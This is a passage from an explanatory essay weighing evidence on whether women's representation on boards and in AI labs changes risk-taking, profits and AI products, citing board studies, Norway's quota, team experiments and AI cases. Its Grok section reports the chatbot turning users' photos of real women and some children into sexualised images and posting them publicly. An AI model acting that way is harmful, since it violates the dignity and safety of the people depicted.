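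To separate these explanations, Sila and colleagues followed each company over time and allowed for its past risk, and the link disappeared. One measure of risk was beta, which is how strongly a company's share price moves with the market. Beta averaged 1.28 in the sample, and adding one woman to a typical board of nine changed it by only 0.003. Reverse causation explained little of the original link, since doubling a company's risk lowered the chance that its next director would be a woman by only 4.5%. Most of the link came from lasting differences between companies that the data did not record.

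The method depends on a strong assumption, which Sila and colleagues acknowledge. Anything that changes over time and affects both the board and the risk must either be in their model or act through past risk. For instance, if ambitious new chief executives both recruited women and took more risks, the added risk could hide a reduction due to the women. The average board also had only one woman, so the study is a poor guide to boards where women hold half the seats.

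In *Boards with many female directors take as many risks as more male-dominated ones*, a blog post about their findings, Gonzalez, Sila and Hagendorff (2016) argue that the case for diverse boards should rest on fairness, not economics. Their results undermine the claim that women make companies safer investments, but are less informative about public safety. Share prices reflect dangers to investors, and a lab could seriously endanger the rest of the world without its share price moving.

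Executives run a company from day to day, so their gender might matter more than that of directors. *Gender and Corporate Finance* (Huang and Kisgen, 2013) compared US companies that replaced a male chief executive or finance chief with a woman to those that replaced one man with another. Companies with male executives made more acquisitions and issued debt more often. Investors also reacted less favourably to their acquisitions, which suggests that the men were overconfident. This is evidence of a real difference in decisions, but companies don't choose executives at random. A board that wants to stop buying other companies may pick a cautious successor, who may be a woman.

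### Norway's quota

Norway came closer to a true experiment in December 2005, when the government gave public limited companies two years to fill roughly 40% of their board seats with women or face liquidation. Women had held about 5% of the seats in 2001. By April 2008, every company had complied.

Ahern and Dittmar (2012), in *The Changing of the Boards*, concluded that the quota had done serious damage. They found that share prices fell when investors first heard about it, and that Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets, dropped over the following years. Even if they were right, the women's gender wasn't necessarily the cause. In an earlier draft, they attributed the loss to the new directors' youth and lack of senior experience, and ruled out gender as the cause.

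Ten years later, Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022), in *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited*, re-examined the same events and reached a different conclusion. On Friday, February 22, 2002, the trade minister, Ansgar Gabrielsen, surprised investors by backing a quota in a newspaper interview. Ahern and Dittmar had measured share prices over the five trading days around that Friday and found a fall of about 2.6% relative to similar US companies. But Gabrielsen withdrew his support the next day. Eckbo and colleagues looked at each trading day separately and found that prices barely moved on the Friday and fell on the Monday, after investors had learned that a quota was less likely.

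It would be wrong to conclude that investors wanted the quota, because even Monday's fall may have been chance. Share prices tend to rise and fall together, so 94 companies on the same day don't provide 94 independent pieces of evidence. If each pair of companies has a correlation of ρ, treating *N* companies as independent understates the standard error of their average return by a factor of

√(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

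With *N* = 94 and a typical correlation of 0.1, the true standard error is 3.2 times the naive one. After Eckbo and colleagues corrected for this, no day in the window showed a significant change. Share prices also did not react significantly to later news about the quota.

Ahern and Dittmar's estimate of the long-term decline had a different flaw. It relied on how many women each company had on its board in 2002, before the quota. But companies with more women tended to be larger, and size itself affects Tobin's Q. The supposed effect of the quota appeared only once the financial crisis began. When Eckbo and colleagues removed five large state-controlled companies, which had come through the crisis relatively well, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

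Norway also seems to have had enough qualified women. The share of directors with experience as a chief executive stayed at about 17%, and *Breaking the Glass Ceiling?* (Bertrand and colleagues, 2019) found that the women who joined boards after the quota were better qualified than those who had served before it. A frontier lab might find it harder to recruit women with doctorates in AI, but not every director needs one.

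Eckbo and colleagues found that any effect of the quota on company value was too small to distinguish from chance, which does not rule out an effect. A board could also make very different decisions without changing a company's value. In *A Female Style in Corporate Leadership?* (2013), Matsa and Miller found that Norwegian companies subject to the quota laid off fewer workers than comparable companies, which raised their labour costs and lowered their short-term profits. Eckbo and colleagues think the fall in profits was probably unrelated to the quota. If the result on layoffs is right, it fits the Swedish finding that women directors care more about other people. Matsa and Miller found no change in how much the companies borrowed, and so no sign that the new boards were more afraid of risk.

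### Profits

Women's share of board seats has only a weak positive correlation with companies' financial performance, though campaigners often claim that diversity makes companies more profitable. The best summary of the research on boards is Post and Byron's *Women on Boards and Firm Financial Performance* (2015), a meta-analysis that pooled 140 studies covering more than 90,000 companies. The correlation was about 0.05 for accounting profits and about 0.01 for market performance, such as share returns.

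Correlations this small are easier to grasp as a bet. If two quantities follow a joint bell curve with correlation *r*, and you pick two companies at random, the one with more women will also be the more profitable one with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

With *r* = 0.05, you would win the bet about 51.6% of the time. Women directors might not be the cause of even that small advantage, since profitable companies can afford to search harder for directors. Post and Byron also found that boards with more women took a larger part in strategy and monitored managers more closely. Close monitoring may matter more than profit for a safety committee.

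The consulting firm McKinsey has published much more dramatic figures. In *Diversity Wins* (2020), it reported that companies in the top quarter for gender diversity among executives were 25% more likely to have above-average profitability than companies in the bottom quarter. This doesn't mean their profits were 25% higher. The result is also hard to check because McKinsey has not published the list of companies it used.

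In *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited*, Green and Hand (2024) tried to reproduce the firm's findings using the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They found no significant link between the diversity of a company's executives and its profits, sales growth or share returns. They also pointed out that McKinsey's profit figures covered the years before it measured diversity, so its results would fit just as well with success leading to diversity.

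Green and Hand tested only racial and ethnic diversity, so their failure to find a link does not apply to McKinsey's figures on gender. People often cite it to refute the case for women executives anyway. Their objection about timing does apply equally to the gender figures.

### A theorem about diverse groups

Some advocates think mathematics has proved the value of diversity. They usually cite Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004), whose main result people often shorten to "diversity trumps ability".

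Hong and Page imagine a problem with many possible answers, each with a value, and one that is best. A problem solver starts at some answer and moves to a better one if it can find one. In a group, the solvers take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can make any further progress. The theorem rests on four main assumptions:

- Solvers never make an answer worse, and they stop when they can't improve it.
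- No solver reaches the best answer from every starting point.
- Wherever the group is, short of the best answer, at least one type of solver in the pool can improve on it.
- One type of solver is better on average than every other type.

Under these assumptions, if the pool of candidates is large enough, a sufficiently large group picked from it at random will do better than an equally large group of the best individuals. The pool contains many copies of each type, so as it grows, the "best" group comes to consist only of copies of the single best solver, who all get stuck in the same places. A large random group includes every type, so somebody can always make progress.

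Suppose a problem has three bad starting points. The best solver can reach the right answer from two of them but gets stuck at the third. A weaker solver can escape only from the third. A hundred copies of the best solver will fail whenever they start at the third point, but a team with one of each solver will always find the right answer.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that Hong and Page's theorem is trivial because its assumptions nearly contain its conclusion. One assumption guarantees that a group with every type of solver will succeed, and another guarantees that a group of identical solvers will sometimes fail. Thompson also gave a counterexample to the theorem as originally stated, though an extra assumption repairs the theorem. Her more important objection was that it doesn't justify conclusions about real teams, whose best members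 are not copies of each other.

Hong and Page had also run a simulation without clones, in which solvers searched a ring of random numbers for the highest one. Teams of ten random solvers scored slightly higher than teams of the ten best. Thompson thought this showed the benefits of randomness, not diversity. The result also depends on the problem. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, found that teams of the best solvers won when the numbers changed more smoothly around the ring. On a smooth problem, a method that works in one place tends to work in others, so expertise carries over.

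The theorem is about cognitive diversity and contains no assumption about gender. It would support putting more women in charge of a lab only if women and men tended to get stuck in different places. Cowgill and colleagues' experiment with machine learning engineers provides a little evidence that they do, since algorithms written by people of the same gender made errors that were more alike. But a lab could also look for people with different blind spots by hiring from different disciplines.

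### Experiments and reviews on teams

Groups have a kind of general ability, according to *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010). The researchers put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and making moral judgements together. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The average intelligence of a group's members predicted this ability only weakly. Groups did better when members took more equal turns to speak, when members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and when more of them were women.

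The correlation with the share of women was 0.23. By the formula above, if you picked two groups at random, the one with more women would do better about 57% of the time. Much of the correlation seemed to come from women's higher scores on the emotion test. Taken at face value, the finding would favour recruiting people who read others well, and all-female groups over mixed ones, so it isn't really about diversity.

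Later tests gave conflicting results. *Smart Groups of Smart People* (Bates and Gupta, 2017) found that individual intelligence explained most of a group's performance and that the share of women made no significant difference. *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl, Woolley and colleagues, 2021) pooled data on 1,356 groups and again found that those with more women did better. The pooled result deserves more weight because it covers far more groups, but Woolley worked on both it and the original study.

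Teams that run businesses, even as an exercise, are closer to a lab's leadership. In *The Impact of Gender Diversity on the Performance of Business Teams*, Hoogendoorn, Oosterbeek and van Praag (2013) varied the share of women in student teams that set up small companies in Amsterdam. Teams with equal numbers of women and men had higher sales and profits than teams dominated by men.

In *The Impact of Gender Composition on Team Performance and Decision Making* (2012), by contrast, Apesteguia, Azmat and Iriberri studied a large online business game for students and found that teams of three women did worse than every other gender combination. These teams also priced less aggressively, spent less on research and development and invested more in social sustainability. The students had chosen their own teammates, so gender may not have caused all of these differences. Even so, the study is some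 of the most direct evidence that groups of women and groups of men run a company differently, and it shows that such differences don't necessarily raise profits.

Any one experiment can mislead, so the average across many studies is a better guide. The largest review, *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024), combined 2,638 estimates from 615 reports. The researchers chose their methods in advance, so they could not pick whichever analysis gave the most striking answer.

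They separated demographic diversity from job-related diversity (such as differences in training) and cognitive diversity. All three correlated positively with performance, but each correlation was below 0.1. This means the more diverse of two teams would perform better at most about 53% of the time. These results give little support to enthusiasts of demographic diversity, or to critics who say that companies should ignore gender and seek diversity of thought, because cognitive diversity also had only a tiny average effect.

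The links were somewhat stronger for complex or creative tasks, and in cultures less tolerant of unequal power. Work at a frontier lab is complex, so the benefit there may be larger than average. But the review measured how well teams performed, not what they chose to do. Two boards could perform equally well financially even if one released a dangerous model and the other withheld it.

### When two seats out of eight matter

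In the earlier example of an all-male board of eight, women replaced four of the men. If they replace only two, and the gap in caution is again *d* = 0.2, the board's average caution rises by

(2/8) × 0.2 = 0.05 standard deviations.

If the lab chose the new women and the departing men at random from their groups, the board would become more cautious in about 58% of cases and less cautious in the rest.

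A small shift in the average can still change some votes. Suppose delaying a release takes five votes out of eight, and each man has a 50% chance of voting to delay. With *d* = 0.2, each woman would have a 58% chance. The chance of a delay would rise from 36% with eight men to 41% with six men and two women, changing about one decision in 23.

That assumes an evenly divided board. If each man had a 10% chance of voting for delay, each woman would have about a 14% chance, and the proposal would pass less than 0.1% of the time with or without the women. Extra caution matters most when one director can decide the outcome, as on OpenAI's six-person board in 2023, where four directors, two of them women, removed Sam Altman as chief executive.

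People who decide what a board discusses, or which tests it sees, can have far more influence than one vote would give them. Chattopadhyay and Duflo model a village council's policy as a weighted average of the leader's preference, with weight α, and the local elite's preference, with weight 1 − α. Replacing a male leader with a woman therefore moves the policy by α times the difference between their preferences. If a board of eight simply averages its members' views, each director has a weight of 1/8, so replacing a man with a woman whose view differs by 0.2 standard deviations (*d* = 0.2) moves the outcome by 0.025 standard deviations. If that director effectively controls half the decision, the same replacement moves it by 0.1.

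In 1993, before it reserved any headships for women, West Bengal reserved a third of ordinary council seats for them. People considered the results disappointing because women became heads of only 196 of the state's 3,324 councils. The head has no veto but is the only full-time member. The equivalent at a lab might be the executive who decides how long safety testing lasts. That person could affect a release more than several outside directors.

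**Critical mass.** Women might also have little influence until there are enough of them. Rosabeth Moss Kanter argued in *Men and Women of the Corporation* (1977) that colleagues treat a lone woman as a representative of all women, which puts her under pressure to fit in. Kramer, Konrad and Erkut interviewed 50 women directors for *Critical Mass on Corporate Boards* (2006) and concluded that boards stop treating women as outsiders once there are about three of them. If that is right, the arithmetic above is too simple, because the first woman on a board might add less than her share and the third might allow all of them to say what they think.

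*Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012) reports an experiment in which groups of five chose a rule for sharing out income. When women were in the minority and the group decided by majority vote, they spoke much less than their share of the group. This gap disappeared when the decision had to be unanimous. A lab with few women on a committee could therefore hear more from them by requiring unanimous decisions.

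Evidence from real boards is less encouraging. In the raw US data, the link between women directors and lower risk weakened with each additional woman, although a critical mass should have strengthened it. Norway provides a tougher test because its quota gave women at least two of the five board seats that shareholders typically filled. Joecks, Pull and Vetter (2013) had studied German companies and put the threshold for a critical mass at about 30% of seats. Norwegian boards passed that level within a few years, yet Eckbo and colleagues found no significant change in the companies' value.

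Few companies have three women on their boards unless a law requires it. Sila and colleagues found that US boards were more likely to appoint a woman when another woman had just left, and less likely to do so when they already had several. Many boards stop at one or two women, which is too few if it takes three to change how a board decides.

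## Has the imbalance shaped AI products?

AI products have often failed women or stereotyped them. In most of the well-known cases, though, training data, customer demand or one powerful man's views explain the result at least as well as a shortage of women on staff. In two of these cases, women held senior posts with power over the product. The best evidence that inventors' gender affects what they make comes from medicine.

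### What women invent

The strongest argument that the imbalance has shaped AI products is that people notice the failures that would affect them, so a team of men can build something that works badly for women without meaning any harm. This could be true even if women are as biased as men, as long as they run into different problems.

Koning, Samila and Ferguson (*Science*, 2021) tested this idea on US biomedical patents filed between 1976 and 2010. They used software from the National Library of Medicine to identify which patents focused on women's or men's bodies and diseases. Patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely than those from all-male teams to focus on women's health. Koning adds in *The Conversation* that the difference appears even within narrow areas such as atrial flutter, a heart rhythm disorder, so it doesn't arise only because women choose fields like gynaecology.

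Koning estimates that if women and men had been equally represented among inventors, there would have been about 6,500 (12%) more inventions focused on women. These figures imply about 54,000 such inventions, roughly one in eight of the 441,504 patents. If one in eight of the men's patents focused on women's health, a 35% higher share for women would be about one in six, so most of what women invented had no special focus on women.

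The effect also depended on whether women led the team. In *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (2020), the same researchers found that when women's share of the inventors in a research area rose by ten percentage points, the share of patents focused on women rose by 1.2 points. Only teams led by women produced this increase, and women in supporting roles made no difference. An earlier working paper, *Female Inventors and Inventions* (2019), had found an effect of 19% for teams that included any woman and 26% for teams led by one. Its explanation is that junior researchers rarely choose their own topics.

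Suppose the same relationship held for projects at an AI lab and grew in step with women's share of its teams. Raising that share from 18% to 50% would multiply the number of projects focused on women's needs by

(1 + 0.35 × 0.50) / (1 + 0.35 × 0.18) ≈ 1.11.

An 11% increase would be worth having, but it would not transform what the lab builds.

The relationship may not hold for AI products. Nobody assigned inventors to teams at random, so women interested in women's health may have been especially likely to become inventors. Koning and colleagues also limit their argument to inventions that target the human body, and write that they "would not make this argument for innovation as a whole". Much of what a general-purpose model does, such as writing code, has nothing to do with bodies. The AI products most likely to fit the pattern are those that deal with faces, voices or sex.

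### Assistants with women's voices

The best-known complaint about the voices of AI assistants is UNESCO's 2019 report *I'd Blush If I Could*. The title is the reply that Apple's Siri used to give when a user called it a slut. Siri, Amazon's Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana and Google Assistant all had women's voices by default in the US. UNESCO argued that this teaches people to think of women as obliging helpers, and that it happened partly because the engineering teams were mostly male. It asked companies to stop making assistants female by default.

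The companies have not published a record of who chose the voices. They defended using women's voices by citing research in which customers preferred them. Siri's history supports an explanation based on local markets. When Apple launched it in 2011, the American version had a woman's voice and the British version had a man's. The same company made both, so the gender of its staff can't explain the difference.

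Customer preference is a weaker explanation for the reply to the insult. Somebody wrote that line, and somebody else presumably approved it. UNESCO had no comparison between mixed and all-male teams to test whether a woman who had heard the insult in real life would have objected, though it is plausible that she would have.

Apple later changed both things UNESCO had criticised. By 2019 Siri was answering the insult by saying it didn't know how to respond, and in 2021 Apple stopped choosing a default voice for English-speaking users. Its technical staff was still mostly male at the time, so public criticism seems to have been enough to prompt the changes.

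### The Sky voice

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. The voice, called Sky, giggled at the male researchers' antics and praised their outfits. Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the film *Her*, said Sky sounded eerily like her and that she had turned down Sam Altman's request to voice the product. OpenAI withdrew the voice but said it belonged to a different actress.

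The columnist Parmy Olson thought the argument about Johansson missed a deeper point, that leading AI companies reinforce stereotypes about women because they employ too few of them. She described the voice as "an obsequious female" and cited the low share of women among OpenAI's technical staff. She wrote that if more women were involved, someone would be more likely to object before a bias became part of a product.

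But a woman, OpenAI's chief technology officer Mira Murati, presented the launch. The *Washington Post* reported that month that OpenAI had hired Sky's actress months before Altman approached Johansson. Murati also seems to have had the final say over the voices. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, told the paper that Murati had been the sole decision-maker and that Altman had been travelling for much of the casting. Two women were therefore closer to the choice than almost any man at the company.

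A weaker version of Olson's argument could still hold. The casting took place in 2023, when ChatGPT read its answers in a fairly even tone. The giggling came with the 2024 model, and OpenAI has not said who shaped the model's manner or who objected to it. Perhaps a larger group of women would have spoken up where one senior woman did not. But if a stereotyped product is evidence of too few women even when a woman approved it, it is hard to see what product could be evidence against the argument.

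Altman had an obvious alternative motive. On the day of the launch he posted the single word "her", apparently referring to the film *Her*. A warm, flattering voice may also keep customers talking.

Olson's other examples mostly concern data. She cites algorithms that underdiagnose women from chest X-rays, and attributes this to training data that skew male. She also cites a Bloomberg investigation in which the image generator Stable Diffusion produced three times as many pictures of men as of women. A team of women training models on the same X-rays or pictures could easily have had the same results.

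One example better supports the claim about attention. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, wrote that academics used to test image models by putting make-up on pictures of women or swapping their jeans for miniskirts. When Luccioni objected, people replied that it was only a benchmark (a standard test). A woman noticed something her colleagues had accepted as normal, but she did not have the power to stop it.

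### Gender Shades

The face recognition audits of 2018 are the clearest case in AI of someone discovering a failure because it affected her. Joy Buolamwini, a Black graduate student at MIT, found that face-tracking software did not detect her until she put on a white mask. She then worked with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru on the study *Gender Shades* (2018).

Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They tested how often commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) correctly identified the person's gender. The highest error rate for any system was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

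In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji tested the three systems again, along with two that the first study had not covered.

| System | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

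The three companies named in the first audit all improved a great deal in little more than a year. Amazon and Kairos, which it did not name, still had error rates similar to those the other three started with. This makes it unlikely that the whole industry was improving at the same pace regardless of the audit. The comparison isn't an experiment, since the five companies differed in other ways. A company that knows which test it will face can also improve more on that test than in general use.

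The case supports the claim about attention, because the companies' own staff had either missed the failure or not thought it worth fixing. Much of the reason was the pictures they used for training and testing. Lighter-skinned faces made up about 80% or more of two widely used benchmarks. But changing who leads the companies may not be the only remedy, because they fixed much of the problem after outsiders published the numbers, with no known change in leadership.

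### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results publicly. The *New York Times* estimated that Grok posted 4.4 million images over nine days, at least 1.8 million of them sexualised images of women. Some of the images showed children. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok over the images, and by mid-January X said it had stopped Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing.

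Elon Musk appears to have been the most important decision-maker. CNN reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the company, that Musk had told xAI staff he was unhappy with restrictions on its image generator. Around the same time, three members of xAI's small safety team announced they were leaving. This case fits the strong claim better than any other, because all 12 of xAI's founders were men and nearly all the victims whose cases reached the press were women and girls.

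However, xAI's leaders knew about the risk without needing more women to point it out, and they accepted it. People had been making fake sexual images of women for years, and Reuters reported that campaigners had written to xAI months earlier to warn of a flood of them. If women leaders would have acted differently, it is probably because their values differed and they would have cared more about the victims. The Swedish survey of company directors gives some indirect support for such a difference in values.

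Comparing xAI with other labs also weakens the explanation. Men founded and run most of its rivals too, but none of those companies released an image tool that produced such pictures in public on anything like this scale. The rivals had safeguards, though imperfect ones, as *WIRED* had reported in December 2025 that some users were getting ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to put women into bikinis. Male leadership can't explain why xAI differed from other companies led by men. Musk's long campaign against what he calls censorship can explain it, as can xAI's strategy of offering what its rivals refused. Grok already had a highly sexualised anime character called Ani (Fortune, 2025).

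### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI spent months planning to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Altman announced the idea in October 2025 and defended it when people objected, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (2025). The company said its principle was to treat adult users like adults.

Demand for adult content also gave AI labs a financial incentive to offer it, and a lab run by women would have faced the same demand. According to Fortune, the research firm Ark Invest found that AI platforms for adult content had captured 14.5% of a market that the subscription site OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5% a year earlier.

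Women and men were on both sides of the decision. Fidji Simo, who ran the part of OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT, told reporters in December 2025 that she expected adult mode to launch in the first quarter of 2026. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whose product policy team wrote the rules for using OpenAI's products, told colleagues that she opposed the plan. She also thought that OpenAI's measures against child exploitation material were too weak and that the company couldn't reliably keep adult content away from teenagers, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*.

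All eight of OpenAI's outside advisers on well-being reportedly agreed with her, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on an erotic chatbot and that minors would find a way to use it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. At one point, the company's age checks were classifying about 12% of under-age users as adults.

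OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) lists four women and four men as the council's members. All had spent their careers studying how technology affects people's emotions and mental health. This shared expertise is a simpler explanation than gender for their agreement about the danger, since the men saw it too.

OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. According to the opening of the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, reprinted in The Currency, OpenAI told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work.

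Landymore suggests that the real reason might have been Beiermeister's opposition to adult mode, and points out that she had also started a mentoring programme for women at a time when the US government was attacking diversity schemes. The evidence is the order of events, which would be the same if OpenAI's account were true. Neither side has published the complaint or the results of any investigation, so outsiders cannot reliably tell who is right.

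Even proof that OpenAI had punished Beiermeister for dissent would not show that her gender mattered. To judge that, you would want to know how OpenAI treated men who raised the same objections. Other employees also opposed the plan, and nobody has reported that OpenAI dismissed them for it.

Less than three months later, OpenAI put adult mode on hold indefinitely. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that some employees had questioned whether the product fitted the company's mission, while investors thought the reputational risk outweighed the commercial gain. OpenAI was also cutting projects it considered peripheral, and said it wanted to study the long-term effects of erotic conversations before launching the feature. In September 2026 there was still no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo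 para adultos* (2026). OpenAI did what Beiermeister had argued for, but probably because of money, lawsuits and bad publicity. TechSpot connects the investors' worries to the legal threats xAI had faced over Grok.

### The experiment with programmers

Each of these cases has several possible causes and happened only once. Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, in which engineers wrote algorithms to predict people's maths scores, is far more informative because the researchers controlled the conditions.

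The engineers worked with data from an international test of adults' skills. In the plan they registered in 2019, Cowgill and colleagues describe the flawed version of the data as a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fit social stereotypes about who is good at maths. This version therefore misrepresented women. Real companies make a similar mistake when they train a model on whatever records they happen to have. The researchers also gave each algorithm pairs of applicants identical except for gender, to see whether the prediction changed.

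Flawed data caused most of the bias in the 8.2 million predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came indirectly, because engineers who received it worked longer and responded more to rewards for accuracy. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers who scored low on a test of unconscious gender bias wrote less biased code.

The other treatments had mixed results. A reminder about bias made the algorithms more accurate, mainly by making their errors less erratic rather than less biased. The plain-language guide to correcting the data reduced bias in the algorithms of engineers who understood and used it. But most engineers given the guide didn't follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

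Combining women's and men's predictions helped because their errors were less alike. Suppose that two algorithms are equally accurate, each with an error variance of σ², and that their errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

If ρ is 0.8 for two men and 0.4 for a man and a woman, averaging reduces the error variance by 10% in the first case and by 30% in the second. (These correlations are only examples.)

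Averaging can't remove a bias that both algorithms share. If a man's algorithm and a woman's each score women five points too low, their average will too. The benefit of a mixed team in this experiment was therefore greater accuracy. A mixed team would make the product fairer only if the two engineers' biases differed.

The result is also easy to overstate. VentureBeat had to correct its headline and article about the study because they misinterpreted the findings. The original claim, which is still in the web address, was that white men are the worst at reducing AI bias. According to the corrected article, individual engineers were all about equally biased.

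The experiment doesn't test the strongest form of the claim, because the researchers chose the problem the engineers worked on. The inventors studied by Koning and colleagues chose their own problems, at least when they led their teams, and there the gender difference was much clearer.

### Talking animals

Bias persists in more recent language models, but it can take odd forms. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to continue a story that begins with an animal saying it must go to a certain place. They varied the animal, the place and the randomness of the output, and collected 23,800 stories. They then used software to identify the pronouns each story used for the animal.

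For comparison, they used a survey by the data journalism site The Pudding (2025), which gave more than 1,300 people nearly the same task. The table's last column leaves out animals with no gender.

| Storyteller | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |
| OLMo3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
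| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |

Across the six models, only 2.2% of the animals were feminine, and more than half of those were cats. The models left animals ungendered more often than people did, but 95% of the animals they gendered were masculine. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers train models to use neutral language to guard against bias, and that this has mostly removed the female characters and left the male ones.

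They calculate that the models were six times less likely than people to create a feminine animal. That slightly overstates the gap, because the people wrote only about a trip to the river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were feminine, which makes the gap a little under five times. The people were also Pudding readers who volunteered, and they may think about gender more than most.

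A result like this is weak evidence that men built the models, as the table shows. OpenAI made both GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 produced masculine animals far more often. Women's share of OpenAI's staff would have had to change enormously to explain that, and nothing suggests it did. A difference in how OpenAI trained the two models is much more likely. Finkley and colleagues also favor this explanation, but they can't confirm it because, as senior researcher Melanie Walsh told the University of Washington, they can only poke at the models "from the outside".

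A model's bias is weak evidence about who built it if nearly any team would have produced the same bias. Suppose 95% of all-male teams and 90% of mixed teams would create a model with a particular bias, because they all train on the same human writing. If you initially thought the team was equally likely to be all male or mixed, seeing the bias should raise your estimate that it was all male from 50% to only about 51%.

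A model's size and the wording of the test also affect the results. The University of Edinburgh's *Gendered by Design* reports that larger language models showed stronger gender stereotypes than smaller ones. In *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) found that adding a little irrelevant context to a prompt caused large shifts in the pronouns that models chose, and weakened or removed the links to cultural stereotypes. The same model, built by the same people, may therefore look biased on one test and much less biased on another.

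Balanced outputs also don't establish that a model came from a gender-balanced team, because an all-male team could have read the research and corrected for it.

### Hiring, audits, data or law

Hiring more women is a slow and unreliable way to fix a failure that somebody has already identified. Women's share of people with the title "member of technical staff" in the US fell between 2021 and 2026, while the companies in the *Gender Shades* audit made large improvements in little more than a year. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, better data improved fairness more than the engineer's gender did, and it helped regardless of who wrote the code.

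Audits are limited because they depend on access, which labs can refuse, and measure only what the auditor chose to measure. Kumar and colleagues' result suggests that an auditor should test the same behaviour in many contexts before trusting a score. Otherwise, a company could improve its result on the one test it failed and claim more progress than it has made.

Law works best where the company has a reason to allow the harm. If xAI's leaders already knew about the sexualised images and wanted fewer restrictions, more information would not have helped, but the bans and threats of legal action had an effect within weeks. Since May 2025 US law has also made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and platforms must now remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. But laws are usually passed after many people have been harmed,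 and they are poorly suited to subtler problems, such as a shortage of female bears in children's stories.

The best argument for hiring more women is that they may notice failures that nobody else has thought to test for. Buolamwini designed her audit because the software had failed on her own face, and women inventors found medical needs that men had overlooked. A lab can get some of this knowledge without changing its staff, by paying people from many backgrounds to try a product before release. That would be quicker than waiting for more women to become leaders, and could cover differences in race, age, disability and language as well as gender.

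However, outside testers can't make a company act on their findings. OpenAI's eight advisers unanimously opposed adult mode, but the company continued with it until investors and staff also objected. In medicine, women changed what their teams invented only when they led those teams. A lab that wants its testers to have influence could give someone, man or woman, the power to delay a release when testers find a serious problem.

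## What has it done to AI research and the people who do it?

Women in AI are somewhat more likely than men to study how technology affects people, and papers led by women receive fewer citations than similar papers led by men. It is unclear whether mixed teams do better research. Nearly all of this evidence comes from universities and open-source projects, not from the frontier labs. Outsiders learn about life inside the labs mostly from disputes and press reports, which often concern speed, secrecy and money as much as gender.

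### Which questions researchers study

If women and men tend to study different subjects, a field made up mostly of men will neglect some questions. In *Gender Diversity in AI Research* (2019), a report from the British innovation foundation Nesta, Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos and Juan Mateos-Garcia looked for such a difference in 74,407 AI papers from an online archive. They inferred the authors' gender from their names and found that 13.8% were women. About 25% of the machine learning papers had at least one woman author, compared with 35% of the AI papers in biology and 40% of those in astrophysics in 2018.

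They also tested whether papers with a woman author differed in content, using software that rated abstracts as similar when they used related words. In the US, UK and Canada, papers with a woman author tended to resemble each other more than they resembled papers by men alone. Among British papers on the social effects of technology, those with a woman author gave more prominence to terms such as fairness, mental health and personality.

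This is suggestive, but the differences reached statistical significance only in certain subjects, countries and years. The comparison also mixes up gender with team size. If a share *p* of authors are women, the chance that a paper with *n* authors includes at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

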